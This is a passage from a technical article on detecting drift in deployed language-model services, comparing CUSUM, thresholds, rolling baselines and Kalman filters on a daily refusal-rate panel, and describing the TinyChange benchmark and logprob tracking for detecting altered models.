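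The first row shows the time between false trips, and the others show detection delays, counting the first day of the shift as day one. CUSUM has fewer false trips than the 3-sigma threshold and detects a one-sigma shift four times as fast. The half-sigma row matters for faults such as the first bug in Anthropic's 2025 account, which in the earlier example would add about three refusals a day. CUSUM would detect a change of that size in just over five weeks, and the threshold in just over five months. For shifts of three sigmas or more, the threshold is slightly faster.

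CUSUM's run lengths have no simple formula, because each day's total depends on the day before. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) says that calculating them exactly involves numerically intractable integral equations, so statisticians compute approximate solutions. For a two-sided CUSUM with these settings, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average run length of 465.44 with no shift and 10.38 with a one-sigma shift. The no-shift figure doubles to 931 for a one-sided CUSUM. The software company SAS lists choosing $k$ and $h$ from such run lengths as one of three main ways to design a CUSUM, and its documentation cites published tables and charts, starting with Kemp's in 1961.

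An operator who has reason to suspect a change can start the total above zero. According to the textbook chapter, starting it at half the limit cuts the delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 to 6.35 days, while the two-sided run length between false trips falls only from 465 to 430. This would suit a monitor on the day a developer announces an update, when a change is more likely than usual.

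### What a spike does to each rule

In the first section's example of a bad server, Monday's 64 refusals were 4 sigma above the baseline and Tuesday was normal. The 3-sigma threshold trips on Monday. The three-in-a-row rule counts one high reading, then resets on Tuesday without tripping. If the CUSUM total was zero before Monday, it rises to 3.5 and does not trip.

But CUSUM keeps part of the spike in its total for days. The total falls by half a sigma a day on average, so it takes about a week to return to zero, and during that week ordinary noise has roughly a one-in-eight chance of pushing it past the limit. The spike also causes an immediate trip if the total was already above 1.5, as it is on about one day in eight in an unchanged system. Together, these give a 4-sigma spike a more than one-in-four chance of causing a false trip. The three-in-a-row rule is much less likely to trip falsely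 here, because a single spike can complete a run only if the readings next to it are also high.

A single reading more than 5.5 sigma above the baseline (at least 74 refusals) makes CUSUM raise a false alarm, even if its running total was zero. So do two successive readings of 59 refusals. Neither trips the three-in-a-row rule, but a fault that lasts three days will trip it.

Capping each day's contribution protects CUSUM from large spikes. For example, the monitor could count any reading above 55 refusals as 55, which limits the daily contribution to 2 sigma. The total then takes at least three days to rise from zero past 5 sigma, however high the readings are. The same arithmetic limits Fearnhead and Rigaill's method.

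The cap barely slows the detection of small shifts, because their readings rarely reach it. It adds about half a day to the delay for a one-sigma shift, but it also makes false trips rarer, so the operator can recover most of the lost time by lowering the limit slightly. The cap delays the detection of large shifts more. If a new policy raised refusals to 19%, the uncapped rule would trip on the first day about 70% of the time, but the capped rule would usually need three days. That may be too slow for a service that suddenly refuses twice as many requests.

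Operators often run a threshold alongside CUSUM to catch large shifts quickly, as *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes. For this panel, the pair could trip falsely as often as every 412 days. The pair would also trip on Monday's bad server, so an operator who adds the threshold loses the protection against spikes. The chapter suggests an EWMA, a running average that favours recent readings, as another compromise.

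### The fastest possible rule

CUSUM's allowance comes from a calculation of how much evidence each reading provides. Let $f_0$ be the probability density of a reading before the change and $f_1$ the density afterwards. The log-likelihood ratio, $\log\frac{f_1(y)}{f_0(y)}$, is positive when a reading fits the changed system better and negative when it fits the unchanged system better. For normal readings and a shift of $\delta$ sigmas, it equals

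$$\log\frac{f_1(y)}{f_0(y)} = \delta y - \frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

With $\delta = 1$ this is $y - 0.5$, the amount CUSUM adds each day. Bartroff and Tartakovsky show that the running total equals the largest sum of these ratios over all possible starting dates. The date a change began is unknown, so in effect the monitor uses the starting date that best fits the data.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ from the first section is the average of this ratio over readings from the changed system:

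$$D = \int f_1(y)\,\log\frac{f_1(y)}{f_0(y)}\,dy$$

For a normal shift it is $\delta^2/2$, so a one-sigma shift provides 0.5 units of evidence a day. In 1971 Lorden proved that any rule with an average run length of at least $\gamma$ between false trips has a worst-case mean delay of at least

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{D}\,\bigl(1 + o(1)\bigr)$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a correction that shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ grows. The worst case covers every possible starting date and every possible series of readings before it. The bound that the first section credited to Lai extends Lorden's result to dependent readings.

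For $\gamma = 931$ and $D = 0.5$, the formula without its correction gives a lower bound of 13.7 days on any rule's mean delay. CUSUM's actual mean delay is 10.4 days, which is possible because 931 days is too short for the correction to be negligible.

CUSUM needs about 5 units of evidence to reach its limit, which takes slightly more than 10 days at 0.5 units a day. The formula instead uses $\log 931$, or 6.84 units. That would be right if a limit of $h$ gave a mean run length of exactly $e^h$, but $e^h$ is only a minimum. Lorden's proof treats CUSUM as a series of tests, with a new one starting each day. On an unchanged system, each test has a chance of at most $e^{-h}$ of ever reaching the limit, so the mean time between false trips is at least $e^h$. For a limit of 5, this minimum is 148 days, less than a sixth of the true mean of 931.

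The minimum is so low for two reasons. The total usually jumps past the limit instead of landing on it, which makes each test less likely to reach the limit than $e^{-h}$ suggests. Tests that start on neighbouring days also share most of their readings, so they tend to reach the limit together and produce a single false trip. The resulting error in the delay stays at three or four days as the limit rises, so it matters less for stricter monitors. With a limit of 10, false trips occur about every 140,000 days, and the formula gives a delay of 23.7 days when the actual delay is about 20.

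George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly, not just approximately, optimal by Lorden's criterion when both distributions are known, as *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) recounts. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) adds that this holds at every false-trip rate. So for a one-sigma shift and a run length of 931 days, CUSUM's worst-case mean delay of 10.4 days is the shortest that any rule, including a more elaborate filter, can achieve with the same readings and assumptions.

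The operator rarely knows the size of the shift in advance, however. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives a formula for the rate at which any running score gathers useful evidence. For normal readings it works out as

$$2k(\delta - k)$$

This rate is largest when $k = \delta/2$, where it equals $D$, so the usual advice is to set the allowance at half the shift the operator most wants to detect. With $k = 0.5$ and a shift of half a sigma, the rate is zero. The total then has no upward trend after the change and reaches the limit only by chance, which takes 38 days on average. An allowance of 0.25 with a limit of 8 shortens the average to 29 days, but a one-sigma shift then takes 11.4 days to detect and false trips occur every 737 days.

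Itkin also shows how far a real detector can be from the bound. Itkin monitors a model's text token by token for the start of a hallucination (a false or unsupported statement), using 33 measurements of each token. With one false trip per 100 tokens, the bound is a delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the hallucinations they caught, and they missed more than two-thirds. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detectors' scores, which captured less than a quarter of the available evidence. But the estimate of that evidence assumes that the 33 measurements are normally distributed and independent of one another, and a CUSUM built on the same assumption took 41 tokens. The 1.3 figure is therefore rough, and the true minimum could be quite different.

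### Fifty metrics at once

Most operators track more than one number. Suppose a monitor checks 50 metrics a day, such as refusal rates on different topics, and trips if any of them is more than 3 sigma above its baseline. If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false trip on a given day is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00135)^{50} = 0.065$$

The monitor therefore has a false trip about every 15 days, although each metric has one only every two years. Metrics computed from the same answers usually rise and fall together, so fewer days have a false trip, but several metrics may trip at once, which an operator could easily mistake for confirmation of drift.

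To restore a rate of one false trip every 741 days across all fifty metrics, the operator has to raise the limit on each to about 4.04 sigma. The mean delay in detecting a one-sigma shift in one metric is then about 840 days, compared with 44 days for a single metric at 3 sigma. With CUSUM at the same overall false-trip rate, the delay rises only from about 10 days for one metric to about 18 for fifty. Lorden's formula predicts this increase almost exactly, because making each metric's false trips 50 times rarer adds $\log 50/0.5$, or 7.8 days. An operator looking for small shifts therefore has a much stronger reason to use a rule with memory when tracking many metrics than when tracking one.

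### Fixed and rolling baselines

These figures assume the operator knows the baseline. In practice the operator estimates it from a period when the system seemed stable, and CUSUM is sensitive to small errors in the estimate. After 30 days of calibration, the average has a standard error of 0.18 sigma, or about one refusal. If the estimate is one standard error too low, normal readings look slightly high and CUSUM has a false trip about every 220 days instead of every 931. If it is one standard error too high, false trips occur only about every 4,700 days, but real shifts take longer to detect. The 3-sigma threshold is less sensitive to these errors, with a false trip about every 410 days if the estimate is too low and every 1,370 days if it is too high.

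A rolling baseline avoids a separate calibration period by comparing each reading with the average of the last $w$ readings. It adapts to harmless changes, but eventually to drift as well. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that after a lasting shift, a threshold with a rolling baseline is more likely to trip only for the next $w$ checks. After that, every reading in the window comes from the changed system, and the chance of a trip returns to the false-trip rate.

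For example, suppose the panel uses a seven-day rolling baseline and its refusal rate moves permanently from 10% to 11.5%. The gap between the new rate and the baseline is 1.5 points on the first day, and it shrinks by a seventh of that each day as new readings enter the average. With a limit at three standard deviations of the gap, the monitor has only about a 6% chance of tripping during that week. After that, the baseline is about 11.5%, so the monitor can no longer detect the change.

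Gradual drift may never open a noticeable gap between the readings and a moving baseline. If the refusal rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.02 percentage points a day, it reaches 17.3% after a year. A baseline that averages the previous seven days lags four days behind, so the typical reading is only 0.08 points above it. A 3-sigma threshold would then trip about every 630 days, compared with every 741 days for a system that is not drifting. If the baseline were fixed at 10%, the threshold would have an even chance of tripping within about 80 days, when the rate was still below 12%.

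CUSUM does not solve this problem because, as Helm and colleagues point out, the baseline absorbs the shift whatever statistic the monitor computes from it. A CUSUM with a rolling baseline keeps the evidence it accumulated while the shift was entering the window, but gains no more afterwards. If drift is so slow that the daily gap stays below the allowance, the total never trends upward.

A monitor with a fixed baseline has the opposite fault, because it trips on changes the operator wants. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate change and detect every kind of harmful drift. This is plausible for a monitor that uses only the readings, since a welcome change and a harmful one can produce the same numbers. An operator often has other information, such as a release note or a sample of the answers, and can use it to decide when to reset a fixed baseline.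 An operator who prefers a rolling baseline can also keep the original and compare the two every month. The gap between them shows how much drift the rolling baseline has absorbed.

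## What a Kalman filter can and cannot separate

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, resembles a compromise between a fixed baseline and a rolling one. It treats the tracked quantity as always drifting slightly and every reading as noisy, and it attributes part of each difference between the predicted and actual reading to drift and the rest to noise. The operator supplies the two variances that determine these proportions, so the filter separates drift from noise only as well as the operator already knows the size of each.

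### A level that wanders

The simplest filter for the 400-prompt panel tracks one hidden number, the true refusal rate $\mu_t$, through the daily readings $y_t$:

$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad y_t = \mu_t + v_t$$

The daily steps $w_t$ have variance $Q$, and the reading errors $v_t$ have variance $R$. Each step carries forward into all later levels, so it counts as drift. Inference noise and transient spikes both count as reading error because they affect only one reading. In *Online Causal Kalman Filtering for Stable and Effective Policy Optimization*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the same two equations when training language models. They smooth a ratio that compares each token's probability under the new and old versions of the model. They explain that a larger $Q$ lets the estimate follow real shifts faster, and a larger $R$ suppresses isolated spikes.

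At each check the filter first predicts. It keeps yesterday's estimate $m$ and adds $Q$ to the estimate's error variance $P$, because the rate may have moved overnight:

$$m_t^- = m_{t-1}, \qquad P_t^- = P_{t-1} + Q$$

Then it takes the new reading and corrects itself:

$$\nu_t = y_t - m_t^-, \qquad K_t = \frac{P_t^-}{P_t^- + R}, \qquad m_t = m_t^- + K_t\,\nu_t, \qquad P_t = (1-K_t)\,P_t^-$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the innovation, the difference between the reading and its prediction, and $K_t$ is the gain, the fraction of the innovation by which the estimate moves. The gain is close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the reading, and close to 0 in the reverse case.

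If $Q$ and $R$ stay constant, the gain settles. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives the settled values as $K = P/(P+1)$ and $P = K + q$, where $q = Q/R$ and $P$ is the prediction's variance in units of $R$. Substituting the second equation into the first leaves $K^2 + qK - q = 0$, so

$$K = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2}$$

For the panel, sigma is 1.5 percentage points. Let $R$ be sigma squared and let $q$ be 0.01. The true rate then typically moves by 0.1 sigma, or 0.15 points, a day, and the gain is 0.095. When the bad server produces 64 refusals on a Monday, 4 sigma too many, the estimate rises by 0.38 sigma, from 10% to about 10.6%. Half of that rise disappears within a week if the following days are normal. If the true rate has moved, the estimate closes 9.5% of the remaining gap at each reading, and half the original gap in about seven readings.

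The filter handles Monday's reading identically in both cases because its gain depends on $Q$, $R$ and the number of readings so far, not on the reading itself. With $q$ set to 1 instead of 0.01, the gain would be 0.62 and the same 64 refusals would move the estimate by 2.5 sigma. The filter splits every deviation between drift and noise according to settings the operator chose before the data arrived, so it does not recognise spikes.

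### The filter as a moving average

The settled update rearranges to

$$m_t = (1-K)\,m_{t-1} + K\,y_t$$

which is an exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, the running mean that the previous section mentioned as a compromise between thresholds and CUSUM. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) proves the equivalence and gives the average's memory as $-\Delta t/\ln(1-K)$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between readings. For a gain of 0.095 and daily readings, the memory is ten days.

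The Kalman filter and the EWMA differ only before the gain settles. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) shows that the one-dimensional filter is an EWMA whose weight changes over time. With no prior estimate of the refusal rate, the filter has a gain of 1 on the first reading, then 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26, much like an ordinary average. It comes within 10% of its final gain after sixteen readings. The filter is better at the start because it depends less on the first reading. After ten readings, the first still has 41% of the weight in an EWMA that started from that reading with a fixed weight of 0.095, but only 9% in the filter. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* notes that the gain settles most slowly when $q$ is small.

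All statistical results on EWMA charts therefore apply to a settled filter, and in particular to an alarm that compares the filter's estimate with a fixed baseline.

### An alarm on the level and an alarm on the innovations

An operator can set an alarm to trip when the filter's estimated level is too far from a fixed baseline, or when its innovations are too large. On the day of a shift, both alarms are based on much the same evidence. Afterwards, the estimated level moves towards the new rate and stays there, while the innovations shrink because the filter's predictions catch up. After a lasting shift of $\delta$, the average innovation is $\delta$ at the first reading, then $(1-K)\delta$, then $(1-K)^2\delta$, and so on towards zero.

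Statisticians call this forecast recovery. *Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes*, Tang's 2011 master's thesis at McMaster University, calculates its effect on detection. Tang's rule is a one-sided EWMA that puts a weight of 0.1 on the newest reading and resets to the baseline whenever it falls below that level. In the first case, Tang applies the rule to steady, independent readings, where it acts like the level alarm of a filter with a gain of 0.1. In the second, Tang applies it to the innovations of a process that wanders according to the filter's model. The table also includes a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of about 4.2, which gives it the same false-trip rate as Tang's rule. All figures are average numbers of readings.

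| Lasting shift | Alarm on the level | Alarm on the innovations | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.5 sigma | 26 | 348 | 28 |
| 1 sigma | 9.4 | 225 | 8.7 |
| 2 sigma | 4.1 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 3 sigma | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The level alarm performs about as well as CUSUM, which agrees with a 1990 finding by Lucas and Saccucci that Tang reports. For the panel, the alarm has a limit of 0.61 sigma, so it trips when the estimated refusal rate passes 10.9%. A single spike would have to exceed 6 sigma to reach that limit from the baseline.

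The innovation alarm catches large shifts almost as fast, but it has little time to catch small ones before the filter adjusts to them. Its average of 225 readings to trip after a one-sigma shift combines two very different outcomes. The figures imply that it trips within the first few weeks a little under half the time. Otherwise, the filter's estimate absorbs the shift, and the alarm then takes about as long to trip as it would on an unchanged system.

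Tang's comparison makes the level alarm look somewhat better than it is, because a step is harder to see in a process that already wanders, and an alarm with a fixed baseline would eventually trip on the wandering. But the innovations also fade after a shift in a system that was steady until then. Suppose the panel's refusal rate moves from 10% to 11.5%, and an alarm trips when a single innovation is more than three standard deviations above zero. With a gain of 0.095, this alarm has about an 11% chance of tripping in the next 30 days, compared with 50% for a 3-sigma threshold on the raw readings with a fixed baseline.

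Gradual drift never produces a large innovation. If the refusal rate rises by 0.02 points a day, as in the earlier rolling-baseline example, the filter's prediction settles about 0.2 points behind it. An operator would have to average about 500 innovations before that offset was three standard errors from zero, and by then the refusal rate would have doubled to 20%. The level alarm would trip within about eight weeks, when the rate was near 11%.

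Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, saw an adaptive filter absorb a change in this way. They worked with forecasting models, not language models. Their Kalman filter corrected the forecasts of three pretrained models, whose weights stayed fixed, on five public data streams such as weather and road traffic. After they introduced a lasting change, an alarm on the uncorrected models' errors tripped within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the 45 matching runs without the change. The same alarm on the corrected forecasts' errors tripped in none of 45 runs. The filter absorbed the change within 96 steps, but the uncorrected models' error scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual size up to step 2,000. The operator therefore needs to keep the original baseline for comparison, as with a rolling baseline.

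### The chi-square test

An innovation alarm needs to know how large an ordinary innovation is. The filter supplies this figure, because an innovation combines the error of the prediction with the error of the reading:

$$S_t = P_t^- + R$$

For the panel's settled filter, $S$ is 1.105 times $R$. Dividing the squared innovation by $S$ gives the normalised innovation squared, $\nu_t^2/S_t$. For several metrics, it becomes $\nu_t^\top S_t^{-1}\nu_t$, where $\nu_t$ is the vector of innovations and $S_t$ is their covariance matrix. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) gives the standard result that, if the model is right, the errors are normal and the variances are correct, this score follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are metrics. Under these conditions, the score for one metric has a mean of 1 and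 exceeds 9 in 0.27% of checks, so a threshold of 9 is equivalent to the two-sided 3-sigma rule.

Many monitors average the score over a window to make it steadier. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (2026), for instance, defines drift in an AI agent as a high average of recent squared innovations. Squaring discards the sign, which carries most of the evidence of a small, consistent shift. Suppose a shift raises 20 successive innovations by half a standard deviation. On average, the mean of their squares rises by 0.25, only 0.8 of its standard error, while the mean of the innovations themselves is 2.2 standard errors above zero. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026) tests the signed mean over a sliding window, which suits this kind of change better. The squared score is better at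 detecting a change in spread, as when a system's answers become more erratic around the same average.

Any error in $R$ affects both tests. In one of Han and colleagues' simulations, the filter held $R$ at about three times its true value, and a score that should have averaged 96 averaged about 30. The error did little harm because their monitor compared each score with recent scores. A chi-square limit would have been nearly useless. With one metric and $R$ three times too large, a nominal 3-sigma limit is really at 5.2 sigma, and a 3-sigma shift has about a 1% chance of crossing it on the first day.

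### Estimating Q and R

A series of surprising readings can mean that the level moves a lot or that the readings are very noisy. Neuroscientists have studied this ambiguity in people and animals that learn about rewards. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, call $Q$ volatility and $R$ stochasticity. Both make outcomes less predictable, but a learner should give new evidence more weight when volatility is high and less when stochasticity is high. A learner that cannot detect stochasticity attributes the noise to volatility and overreacts to it. Piray and Daw suggest that this may explain some features of anxiety.

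A monitor can go wrong in the same way. In the panel with 80 contested prompts, sampling alone gave a standard deviation of 1.12 points, and daily disturbances raised it to 1.5, although the system never drifted. Suppose the operator sets $R$ from the sampling noise alone, at 1.12², or 1.25, and attributes the rest of the day-to-day variation to $Q$. The difference between two successive readings has variance $Q + 2R$, which for this panel is 2 × 1.5², or 4.5, so the operator concludes that $Q$ is 2. That makes $q$ equal to 1.6 and the gain 0.70, so the filter mistakes most of the effect of each bad server for drift.

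The order of the readings contains the missing information. Piray and Daw point out that volatility raises the correlation between neighbouring outcomes and stochasticity lowers it. In this model, successive differences have the covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_t - y_{t-1},\; y_{t-1} - y_{t-2}) = -R$$

because the error in the middle reading raises one difference and lowers the other. In the example the covariance is −2.25, so $R$ is 2.25 and $Q$ is zero, as it should be. Piray and Daw's own model estimates both quantities at once, using many simulated guesses that it reweights after each outcome, and it recovers the right pattern when they vary the two separately.

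But a daily panel supplies too few readings to do this well. The differences between consecutive readings follow a first-order moving average with coefficient $1-K$. In large samples, the best estimate of that coefficient has a standard error of $\sqrt{(1-(1-K)^2)/n}$ after $n$ readings. For a true gain of 0.095 and a year of daily readings, the standard error is 0.022. The 95% range for the gain then runs from 0.05 to 0.14, and the values of $q$ at the two ends differ by a factor of eight. After only three months, the range extends almost to zero, the gain for a system that doesn't drift at all.

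Repeating prompts is a much faster way to measure the sampling part of $R$. Two answers to the same prompt, a few seconds apart, come from the same system, so any disagreement between them is noise. If the operator asks all 400 prompts twice, about 40 of the 80 contested ones give two different answers. That count has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so one day's repeats measure the sampling variance to within 11%, and a month's to within 2%. The operator still needs readings from different days to estimate the day-to-day disturbances, but the covariance is now needed only for that part of $R$.

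Estimating $R$ while the filter runs can itself cause false trips. Han and colleagues simulated a stream without drift and compared 19 versions of their system, all with the same 500-step warm-up. The eleven that learned $R$ during monitoring each tripped in all 60 runs, while the eight that held $R$ fixed each tripped in one to three. The learned estimate of $R$ was still converging when monitoring began, so the error scores rose slowly from about 90 to 96, which the monitor flagged as drift. Extending the warm-up to 2,000 steps or more removed every false trip.

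On real data, fixing $R$ made no difference, and the monitor tripped in all 45 runs without an introduced change. Much of the problem was autocorrelation in the forecast errors. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so successive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values and their errors were correlated. Han and colleagues simulated this overlap by itself, with the true parameters known, and the number of runs with a false trip rose from two or three in 60 to 58 or 59. Real streams are also autocorrelated themselves, and the uncorrected models' errors were enough to trip the monitor in all 45 runs.

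Data seldom determine $Q$ well, so an operator may do better to choose it. Rearranging the equation for the gain gives $q = K^2/(1-K)$. An operator who wants a memory of about ten readings can set the gain to 0.095, which gives a $q$ of 0.01. This value reflects how fast a change the operator wants the estimate to follow and is not an estimate of how much the system actually drifts.

### Contested inputs

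The amount of noise also depends on what the panel asks. For batches of the same size, the sampling variance is 2.8 times as large at a refusal probability of $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.1$. A filter can allow for the difference by using a separate $R_t$ for each reading:

$$K_t = \frac{P_t^-}{P_t^- + R_t}$$

If the panel's settled filter receives one contested batch, the prediction variance stays at 0.105 but the reading's variance is 2.8, so the correct gain for that reading falls from 0.095 to 0.036. (If every batch were contested, the gain would settle at 0.058.) A reading 6 points too high would then move the estimate by 0.2 points instead of 0.6. The lower gain protects the estimate from spikes on the inputs most likely to produce them.

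It also hides drift that appears first on those inputs. Suppose the monitor sends 400 ordinary prompts on six days of the week and 400 contested ones on Sundays, and measures each batch from its own baseline. A change in the system then raises refusals on the contested prompts from 50% to 60% and leaves the ordinary ones unchanged. Each Sunday's reading is now 10 points high on average, but with a Sunday gain of 0.036 it raises the estimate by less than 0.4 points, and almost half of that is gone by the next Sunday. After several weeks the Sunday peaks level off at about 0.8 points above the baseline. The level alarm trips at 0.9, so it goes off only when noise raises the estimate further. With a gain of 0.095 on every reading, the first Sunday would on average have been enough to trip the alarm, but there would also be more false trips. A separate check on the contested batch would work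 better than either gain, because 10 points is four standard deviations for that batch.

The filter gives contested inputs a low weight because it assumes that drift moves every batch by the same number of percentage points. The section on noise in unchanged models argued that a small change is more likely to shift the log-odds of different answers by similar amounts. In log-odds the sampling variance of a batch of $n$ prompts is about

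$$\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

which makes the contested batch 2.8 times less noisy than the ordinary one. For a filter that tracks log-odds, the correct gain on the contested batch is therefore 0.23 instead of 0.036. The data and the sampling noise are the same in both cases. Only the assumption about how drift spreads across inputs has changed, and it has changed the gain by a factor of six. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) uses this scale to track a drifting rate of defects from counts. The ordinary Kalman filter is no longer exact there, because counts are not normal and the log-odds scale is curved, so the paper approximates the answer with a particle filter, which follows many simulated levels at once.

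Drift, like noise, can depend on the input, since behaviour is more likely to change on some topics than on others. *Voltic* (Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray, 2026) describes a filter in which the current input sets the variances of both drift and noise. The filter serves as the memory inside a language model and determines how strongly each new token overwrites what the model has stored. It recalled more than every alternative tested when stored associations changed, when some observations were wrong, and when both happened. But the network learned its variances from a huge number of predictions that could be checked against the actual text. A monitor's operator has no such record of which past readings were drift, except where somebody made a change on purpose.

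### Discarding outliers

Many tracking systems use gating, which drops any reading whose normalised innovation squared is above a limit. This stops a bad server from moving the estimate, but it can also keep out a real change. Suppose the panel's filter discards innovations of more than three standard deviations, or 4.7 points, and a new policy raises the refusal rate from 10% to 19%. The first day's reading is about 9 points above the prediction, and the filter has only about a 1.5% chance of accepting it. If the filter rejects it, the estimate stays at 10% and the next day's reading is about as far from the prediction. The prediction's variance grows by $Q$ on each day without an update, which slowly widens the limit, but there is still an even chance that the filter accepts none of the first 30 readings, in which case the level alarm does not detect the change during that month.

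Gating also distorts the estimate of noise. As Or shows, the innovations that pass the gate have a smaller variance than the full set, even when nothing is wrong with the filter. With two metrics and a gate that should accept 95% of readings, the average score of the accepted readings is 1.685 instead of 2. A program that tunes $R$ until the average returns to 2 therefore makes $R$ too small. In Or's simulated tracking problem, such tuning reduced $R$ to about 80% of its true value, and the share of valid readings that the filter accepted fell from 93.6% to 91.0%. Dividing the score by the known shrinkage factor before tuning kept $R$ within about 4% of its true value.

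The same thing happens to an operator who discards readings beyond two sigma and then recalculates sigma from the rest. The first pass discards 4.6% of ordinary readings and shrinks sigma by 12%, so the second pass discards more. If the operator keeps recalculating on fresh data, the limit settles at about 1.45 true sigmas and the monitor discards 15% of ordinary readings.

Capping an innovation is safer than discarding it. If the panel's filter treats any innovation above 4.7 points as 4.7, Monday's bad server moves the estimate by 0.45 points. A permanent rise to 19% moves it by about that much every day, so the level alarm trips on the third day. An operator who prefers to discard large innovations can count the rejections and restart the filter after three in a row in the same direction.

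Restarting the filter too readily is also risky, because a restart raises its uncertainty and therefore its gain. If the cause was only a spike, the filter then absorbs most of that spike into its estimate. Han and colleagues saw this when a disturbance in the weather data lasted three steps. Their system raised an alarm and reset the filter's error variance. With two of the three forecasting models, its errors then grew without limit in every run. With the third, the final error was at least seven times that of a filter with no alarm. Removing only the reset prevented most of the damage.

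### Where the filter earns its complexity

For one metric with the same number of prompts every day, the filter has no advantage over an EWMA or a CUSUM. It becomes useful when the amount of information varies from day to day, because it recalculates its gain for every reading. If one day's panel shrinks from 400 prompts to 100, the sampling variance quadruples and that day's gain drops from 0.095 to 0.026. With 1,600 prompts, the gain is 0.30. These figures assume that sampling is the only noise. Any day-to-day disturbance would keep the gain for the 1,600-prompt day below 0.30.

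Missing readings need no special treatment. The filter skips the update and keeps adding $Q$, so after a week without data its gain on the next reading is 0.15 and the old estimate counts for less. When a developer announces a new version, an operator can raise the gain in the same way by adding 4 sigma squared to the prediction's variance that day, which allows for a jump of about 2 sigma. The gain is then 0.80 for the first reading after the release, 0.45 for the second and 0.31 for the third, and it returns to normal over the next few weeks. The estimate reaches the new level quickly, and the operator can compare it with the baseline from before the release. An EWMA with a fixed weight would still be less than halfway to the new level after five days.

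The filter has its largest advantage when metrics are correlated. Suppose a monitor tracks refusal rates on two topics, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because a bad server affects both. If both rates are 2 standard deviations too high on the same day, a monitor that treats them as independent computes a chi-square score of 8, which it expects noise to reach on only 2% of days. The filter accounts for the correlation and computes 4.4, which noise exceeds on 11% of days. If one rate is 2 standard deviations too high and the other 2 too low, the independent score is again 8, but the filter's is 40, which noise would almost never produce. Separate 3-sigma thresholds on the two rates would miss this second case.

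The operator has to estimate those correlations first. Fifty metrics have 1,275 variances and covariances in $R$ and another 1,275 in $Q$, but a daily panel provides only 365 readings of each metric a year. A filter this large is practical only if the operator assumes a simpler structure, such as one shared disturbance per server plus independent noise in each metric.

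## Tests on models that were changed on purpose

Most of the run lengths and delays in the last two sections come from calculations for shifts of a known size in readings with known noise. To measure how well a test detects changes in real language models, researchers need to know whether a model has changed, and the surest way is to change it themselves. They therefore alter a copy of an open model and see whether the test can distinguish it from the original.

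In early studies of commercial services, the researchers did not control how the models changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested machine-learning services in 2022 and found significant shifts in a third of them, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Their 2023 study of GPT-4 compared two versions that OpenAI had openly released as different. Neither study could show how small a change a test can detect. TRAP, a 2024 method, identifies a model with a specially designed prompt, but designing it requires the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

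### The TinyChange benchmark

For their 2025 paper on log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model. The size of the alteration doubles from one copy to the next within each series:

| Alteration | Smallest | Largest | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
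| Removing the smallest weights | 1 in 1,024 | all | 11 |
| Removing weights at random | 1 in 1,024 | all | 11 |
| Adding random noise to every weight | standard deviation of 1/32,768 | standard deviation of 1 | 16 |

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, here one conversation per step. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. Chauvin and colleagues used real conversations between users and GPT-4 because they resemble what the models already produce, which makes the change hard to detect. They applied TinyChange to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which gave 290 altered copies.

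The changed copies range from a model that has lost all its weights, which any test should detect, to one given a single extra training step on one conversation, which few users would notice. A test's average score over the benchmark therefore depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard cases.

### Logprob tracking

The method that Chauvin and colleagues propose, logprob tracking, ignores the text of the reply. Some services can return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually the top 5 to 20, along with the token they picked. The test uses these numbers in four steps:

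1. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities. It does this $N$ times to set a baseline and $N$ times later on.
2. Some tokens make the top 20 in one reply and miss it in another. The monitor fills each gap with the lowest log probability in that reply, because the missing value cannot be higher.
3. For each token $i$, it averages the log probability over the baseline replies, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and over the later ones, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. The monitored statistic is the average gap over all $n$ tokens:

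$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

4. It shuffles all $2N$ replies into two random groups of $N$, recalculates $S$, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an $S$ at least as large as the real one.

For example, suppose only two tokens appear. One token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.56 and the other's from −1.20 to −1.08, so $S$ is 0.09. If the model has not changed, the real grouping is equivalent to a random shuffle, so many of the shuffles should also reach 0.09. If almost none do, the monitor trips.

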